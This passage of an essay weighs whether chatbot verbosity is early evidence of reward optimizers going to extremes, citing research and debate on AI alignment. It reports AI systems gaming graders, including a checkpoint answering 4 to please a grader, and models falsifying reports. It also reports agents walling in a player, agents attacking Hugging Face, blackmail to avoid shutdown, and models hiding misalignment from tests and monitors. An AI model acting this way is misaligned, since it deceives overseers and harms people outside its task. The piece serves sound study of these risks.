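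Højmark and colleagues applied the test to several saved checkpoints from one OpenAI o3 training run. The run used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across three neutral features of coding style, the grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap stayed near zero and changed less. Training therefore seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not to authority in general.

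The same thing happened with honesty. In one evaluation, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it needs the tool to finish its task. In another, it faces negative consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. The model's honesty at the late checkpoint depended heavily on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty or finishing the task at any cost, while this belief had made little difference at the early checkpoint.

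A separate example closely resembles the choice that defines Turner's reward optimizer. A user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, and a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. One example doesn't show that it would make this choice reliably. In the coding tests, the model could satisfy the grader and still write a working program, so those results don't show a preference for reward over the task.

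To validate the measure, the researchers tested it on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models to cheat for reward. In the one based on the open model gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average grader gap on comprehensions from 33 points to 86. The gap changed much less in the other, based on Kimi K2.5, which Redwood had also judged to have absorbed the cheating less deeply. Højmark and colleagues then trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to flatter the user, one to flatter the grader and one to flatter OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, one of four coding evaluations, the measure correctly identified whom each version had been trained to flatter.

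The upward trend comes from a single training run, so other runs might not show it. The measure also doesn't distinguish a model that values a grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to reach some other goal. It does show that beliefs about the grader changed what the model did in the late o3 checkpoints. Reading the model's reasoning can't establish this, because a model can act on such beliefs without mentioning them.

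The tests covered coding style and honesty, but the method could work for length too. Researchers could take two copies of a chatbot that training had made wordy. They could give one copy documents in which graders reward brevity and users want detail, and give the other copy documents in which those preferences are reversed. If both copies wrote equally long answers, the wordiness would probably be a habit. If the first copy wrote much shorter answers, the model would be adjusting its length to suit the grader.

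The distinction matters for the premise about stranger extremes because a model that reasons about what its grader will reward can search for high-scoring options itself, including ones it never tried in training. Such a model would resemble the cauldron machine much more closely than a model that pads its medical answers. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as companies scale up reinforcement learning and models become more aware of their situation.

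### Whether current systems already go to extremes

The debate under Grace's post was partly about whether machine-learning systems show edge instantiation at all. Grace had pointed to realistic faces made by a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real photographs. A face is hard to define, but the system had learned to draw one without drifting to a bizarre extreme.

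One critic objected that nobody had searched for the extreme, and argued that the image the discriminator rated most confidently as a face would probably be horrifying. A defender of Grace's point answered that people don't usually run that search unless they want something horrifying, and that the new systems therefore do solve the problem if people use them properly.

Another participant described systems that generate plans much as image generators produce pictures. Increasing the scoring network's influence gives plans that score higher but look less realistic, and reducing it gives more ordinary plans with lower scores. The coefficient β plays a similar role in RLHF. The critic and the defender were therefore mostly describing different points on the same tradeoff.

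They still disagreed about which setting developers will choose. The critic thought that systems which imitate existing examples can't surpass human performance, so developers who want more will have to use reinforcement learning, where these errors appear quickly. Events since 2022 support the critic's prediction about developers, because every leading AI company is now scaling up reinforcement learning, according to Højmark and colleagues. But the errors are less uniform than the critic implied, since some of the reinforcement-learning runs on length ended far from any limit.

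In a later, separate discussion of language models, one researcher suggested that they don't really cause edge instantiation, plausibly because something in them pulls their outputs toward the normal. They may behave a little like a system that picks at random from a range of good options instead of always taking the best. The researcher wasn't sure this would hold for a system creative enough to find plans nobody had thought of.

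Someone replied that language models do show edge instantiation when people give them a goal in an unusual situation. When Claude Sonnet was asked to collect wood in Minecraft, it took the wood from a person's house. A Claude model asked to protect a player kept teleporting to them and building walls whenever monsters came near, which left the player safe but unable to move or have fun. The researcher partly accepted the point, but thought the model might have failed to recognize the house.

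The walls match Yudkowsky's argument more closely than any wordy answer does. An agent was choosing actions to serve a goal that left out the player's freedom, and that freedom fell close to its minimum. Yudkowsky used almost the same example when he wrote that maximizing human safety would drive human freedom to zero. But these are anecdotes, and without knowing how often the models did this, or whether they compared other plans first, we can't tell whether they were searching for maximum safety or had a clumsy idea of what protecting someone involves. The goal also came from a user's request, so we can learn little from these episodes about what training on a graded proxy does.

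In a much more serious case, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organization METR, that the agents' main motive seemed to be interest in how a test's scorer worked.

Unlike verbosity drift, the attack took place during an evaluation, and the agents coordinated it over several days. It also harmed a company outside the test, whereas a wordy answer mostly wastes its reader's time. The attack only partly resembles edge instantiation, because learning how a scorer works is not the same as reaching the highest score, and no known graded reward had an attack of this kind as its maximum. If METR's account of the motive is right, the attack is better evidence that agents take an interest in their graders than that training drives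 them to extremes.

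## What easy repair proves

People who doubt that AI is heading for catastrophe can read the history of verbosity as good news. Researchers noticed that answers were getting longer, counted the tokens and reduced them with ordinary tools such as balanced data and length penalties. They didn't need a theory of powerful optimizers. On this view, developers should respond to an imperfect proxy by training a model, looking at what went wrong, correcting the score and training again.

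The argument requires only that people see errors and correct them before they do much damage, not that anyone write a perfect scoring function. It has some support from theory, since Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that revising a proxy at regular intervals can keep real utility rising. Trials of remedies also give it some support. In the best of them, answers stayed at their original length while quality rose.

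Calling the repair "easy" is a slight exaggeration. Most of the remedies that Singhal and colleagues tried in 2023 worked badly, and in September 2026 Plesner and colleagues still saw answers grow almost to the length cap. But a skeptic can answer that a remedy only works for people who use it, and that three years is a short time to find one.

### Researchers who think the problem is tractable

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose made a general version of this argument in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, according to Byrnes's critical reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). Pope, a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, is quoted in the university's *The conscience of AI* as saying that many early arguments about AI "turned out to be totally wrong".

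Pope and Belrose base their argument partly on how much access developers have to a model. Gradient descent changes a network's weights directly, while a parent or an employer can influence a person only from outside. Developers can also reset a model's memory and repeat an experiment exactly. Pope and Belrose add that human values are easy for a model to learn, so a model should pick them up before it becomes capable enough to destroy civilization. Each generation of controllable systems could then help people control the next. The argument covers AI in general, and verbosity would be one small example in its favour.

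Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, offers more direct evidence in *Alignment is not solved*. In early 2025, models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning were lying or cheating on tests, which worried him enough to write an internal memo. He now says the memo "didn't age well". Anthropic measures such behaviour by having one model try to lure another into misconduct while a third judges the transcript. By this measure, its models improved markedly between May and November 2025. To reduce agentic misalignment, such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, the company added some supervised examples, reinforcement-learning prompts and synthetic data for the reward model. Leike reports that the rate of agentic misalignment has been "essentially 0" since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

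Boaz Barak of OpenAI is more guarded. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he writes that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not fast enough for the rising stakes, and he lists reward hacking among the remaining problems. Adrià Garriga-Alonso goes further in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, and is "fairly convinced" of the title's claim. He contrasts the classic story, in which optimization pressure on proxies makes an AI value things that people don't, with the models he sees, which are "really nice and somewhat naive". According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he left his job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work.

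Leike and Barak both wrote before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack makes it harder to accept a general claim that such problems are under control, though it doesn't refute Leike's figures, which concern another company's models.

### The forecast that early faults would look easy to fix

Yudkowsky anticipated the skeptics' argument in his 2016 page on edge instantiation. He warned that such mistakes might not appear in early systems, or might do no great harm there and seem easy to patch. People who preferred to learn from experience would then wrongly believe that they had dealt with the problem. He wrote this long before ChatGPT, so it wasn't an excuse made up afterwards.

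Nate Soares made a similar point against Pope and Belrose in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*. In his example, someone trains squirrels to reproduce, and the squirrels do it well. Nobody expects squirrels to invent birth control, so the fact that they don't is "no substantial evidence" about what they would invent if they were smarter. Samin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, says he had predicted that weak systems could oversee other weak systems safely, and so learned little about superhuman systems when they did.

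This reply works as a defence, because an easy repair can't count heavily against a theory that leads us to expect easy repairs at first. But it also limits how much support the theory can gain from the same evidence. Once verbosity has appeared, developers either repair it easily or they don't, so the probabilities of those two outcomes must add up to 1 under each view. Suppose easy repair has a probability of 70% under the alarming view and 90% under the reassuring view. An easy repair then multiplies the odds in favour of the alarming view by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. A failure would have multiplied them by 0.3/0.1, or 3. No choice of numbers lets both outcomes raise the odds. Someone who would have cited a failed length penalty as support for Yudkowsky therefore has to count a successful one as slight evidence against him.

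One way out is to say that easy repair was equally likely on both views. Then the repair doesn't count against the alarming view, but a failed repair wouldn't have supported it.

The theory does give a reason to expect length in particular to be easy to fix. The entry *patch resistant* uses that term for problems that most simple fixes just move elsewhere, and it gives two main sources. In one, the AI pursues a strategy that serves many different goals, so when people block one route it takes a similar one. In the other, the behaviour people want is too complex to describe briefly. A chatbot needs no such strategy to pad its answers, and a sensible length is simple enough that GR³ could control it with a single factor. On this account, repairing verbosity doesn't test patch resistance. But the same reasoning makes verbosity a poor example of the problem Yudkowsky described. Anyone who presents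 wordy chatbots as an early case of edge instantiation can't consistently dismiss their repair because length is a special case.

### What verbosity does to the odds

Bayes' rule gives the effect of an observation $E$ on the odds between an alarming view $A$ and a reassuring view $R$:

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid R)}$$

Suppose verbosity drift had a probability of 0.95 under the alarming view and 0.85 under the reassuring view. Observing the drift multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.1. Someone who thought the alarming view 20% likely should now think it about 22% likely. The change is small because the drift was likely under both views. A reward model that slightly favours length will lengthen answers whether or not more capable systems go to dangerous extremes.

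If answers had stayed the same length, the odds of the alarming view would have been multiplied by 0.05/0.15, cutting its probability from 20% to about 8%. The observation was therefore a test of the alarming view, but both sides expected the view to pass.

The easy repair roughly cancels the gain. With the factor of 0.78, the combined factor is 0.87, which lowers the probability of the alarming view from 20% to about 18%. If easy repair had a probability of 85% instead of 70% under the alarming view, the combined factor would be 1.06 and the result would be about 21%. These figures are invented, but they show how little the episode changes the estimate of anyone who thinks both views predicted most of it.

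More similar cases don't add much evidence. Ten independent observations, each with a ratio of 1.1176, would roughly triple the odds. But verbosity, goblins and stock phrases come from similar kinds of training. Once one of them has been seen, the others become more likely under both views, so each new case has a ratio even closer to 1.

### Observations that would separate the views

The two views differ much more on what happens to a repair as training grows. Suppose developers fix a fault, then use ten times as much reinforcement learning without changing the remedy. The repair might have a 40% chance of holding if the alarming view is right and a 90% chance if the reassuring view is right. If we started with a 20% probability that the alarming view is right, that probability would fall to 10% if the repair held and rise to 60% if it failed.

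Leike's account is the nearest thing to such a test, since agentic misalignment stayed near zero across several models while companies were scaling up reinforcement learning. This is favourable evidence, but unlike in the imagined test, Anthropic kept adjusting its methods from model to model. The result is therefore better evidence about continued iteration than about whether a fixed repair lasts.

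The measurement is also uncertain, as Leike says. Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, and may behave better when they do. Anthropic found a training dataset that made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests and removed it. The finished model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. Leike concludes that test awareness explains only a small part of the improvement, though he can't say whether the same is true of other companies' models.

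Testing this for length would take fairly little compute. Researchers could train models of several sizes with GR³, keep the strength of its length factor fixed, and run them far beyond the 400 steps of the original chat experiments, tracking other habits as well as length. If answers stayed short and no other habit grew, the claim that blocking one extreme leads to another would lose support at the scales tested.

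It would also be useful to observe whether people can repair faults they can't easily see. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, uses a scale of difficulty that runs from building a steam engine, through the Apollo programme, to solving P versus NP, an unsolved problem in computer science. He places alignment at the steam-engine end if it requires only training away faults that are easy to detect, and in that case he expects developers to succeed. He thinks the Apollo level is still quite possible, because developers have so far met only the easy versions of the hard problems.

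Researchers could test this with what Hubinger calls model organisms, models in which they deliberately create a fault to study it. One team could plant a hidden fault, and another could try to find and remove it without being told what it was. If the second team succeeded, that would support the skeptics much more than another fix for wordiness would, although a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises on its own.

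Hubinger also points to training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business. In early 2024 he gave a 20–25% chance that enough of this training would lead to catastrophe, because gathering money and influence helps with almost any such task. Little of this training had happened when he wrote in late 2025. Agents trained this way would be strong evidence for the alarming view if they kept acquiring resources after finishing their work, despite repeated correction, and would support the skeptics if they simply did the job.

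### Why this repair was possible

Four features of verbosity made it easy to repair:

- The fault is visible in every answer.
- It reduces to a number.
- It costs little while it lasts.
- The model does not work to hide it.

A dangerous proxy failure might lack any of these.

Anyone who reads a padded answer can see the padding, but a dangerous fault might appear in one answer in a million, as in the heavy-tailed case that Kwa and colleagues analysed, or in work too complicated for a person to follow. Hubinger argues that iteration depends on someone being able to read a transcript and tell whether it is bad. Leike accepts that this will get harder, and compares training a system beyond human understanding to improving its score on a test that "you can't look at and don't fully trust".

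The skeptics answer that other models can do the looking. Barak writes that perhaps the most important good news so far is that models show no very significant scheming or collusion, which lets developers use them to monitor one another. There are two objections to relying on this indefinitely. In a comment under Byrnes's post, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research points out that one generation of models might keep the next from causing a disaster without making it trustworthy. The chain that Pope and Belrose describe could then break at the following step. A commenter on Leike's essay says that human science corrects itself because different people make different mistakes, whereas closely related models may all make the same one.

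Developers can also measure length by counting, but to train for honesty they have to rely on someone's judgment of whether an answer is honest, which is another imperfect proxy. Sam Marks, another commenter on Byrnes's post, worries that training for what looks good to evaluators will teach systems to deceive them with subtle errors.

Leike thinks researchers can make many of these things measurable. Automated audits already score misconduct, and in other areas he suggests writing a rubric, optimizing against it and refining it until it is hard to exploit. The medical run shows how an early round of that process can go wrong, but it also supports him, because judges working without the rubric caught the problem. The approach should work wherever such an independent check exists, but it is unclear what the check would be for research that no human can evaluate.

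The two sides differ most on the consequences of failure. A wordy model wastes some time and money, and then its developers train another one. Soares doubts that developers could do the same with a system able to subvert humanity, since people would not survive to "thumbs-down, retrain, and try again". He expects a first theory of how such a system behaves to fail, as first theories usually do. Even Newton's mechanics, after centuries of success, failed at high energies.

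Garriga-Alonso replies that there will be no single decisive attempt, so people can fail many times and learn from it. In remarks that Transformer quotes, he argues that a new model won't gain an overwhelming advantage over everything else, because models need huge amounts of capital, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far progressed very smoothly. Pope answers that a system learns values early, so it would be aligned before it was capable of catastrophe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is less confident that small failures will prepare people for large ones. He expects trouble especially when systems become more powerful than humans, because the range of actions open to them then expands radically. Smooth progress on benchmarks doesn't settle this, because a gradual gain in ability can still make a new action possible.

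A model that pads its answers doesn't hide the padding, but Hubinger expects future models to be better at hiding their misalignment. Developers have easily caught the misaligned models found so far, often because the models wrote down their reasoning, but models are getting better at recognizing tests. Barak agrees that if models began to scheme, even measuring their alignment would become hard.

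Pope and Belrose answer that a secret plan to kill people takes up part of the network, and they expect training to repurpose that part for something that raises the score. Samin objects that a capable model with almost any goal could earn a high score by playing along, so training would improve its performance and leave its goal alone. The disagreement depends on whether keeping the secret lowers the model's reward during training. If it does, Pope and Belrose are right that training will tend to remove it. If it doesn't, training puts no pressure on the secret, just as GRPO favors no answer when every answer in a group gets the same score. Verbosity isn't evidence for either side, because a padded answer involves no secret goal.

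Repair may also require that the people able to fix a fault want to. Long answers annoy customers and use up computing time, so companies had reasons to shorten them. Byrnes would remain pessimistic even if controlling AI had an easy technical solution, because he expects some people to ignore it and build systems that single-mindedly pursue profit, military victory or fame. A skeptic can reply that an agent nobody can control is a bad product, and that companies already have commercial reasons to prevent the faults they can see. That reply is weaker for a fault that raises profits until it causes serious harm, because the company would have less reason to look for it.
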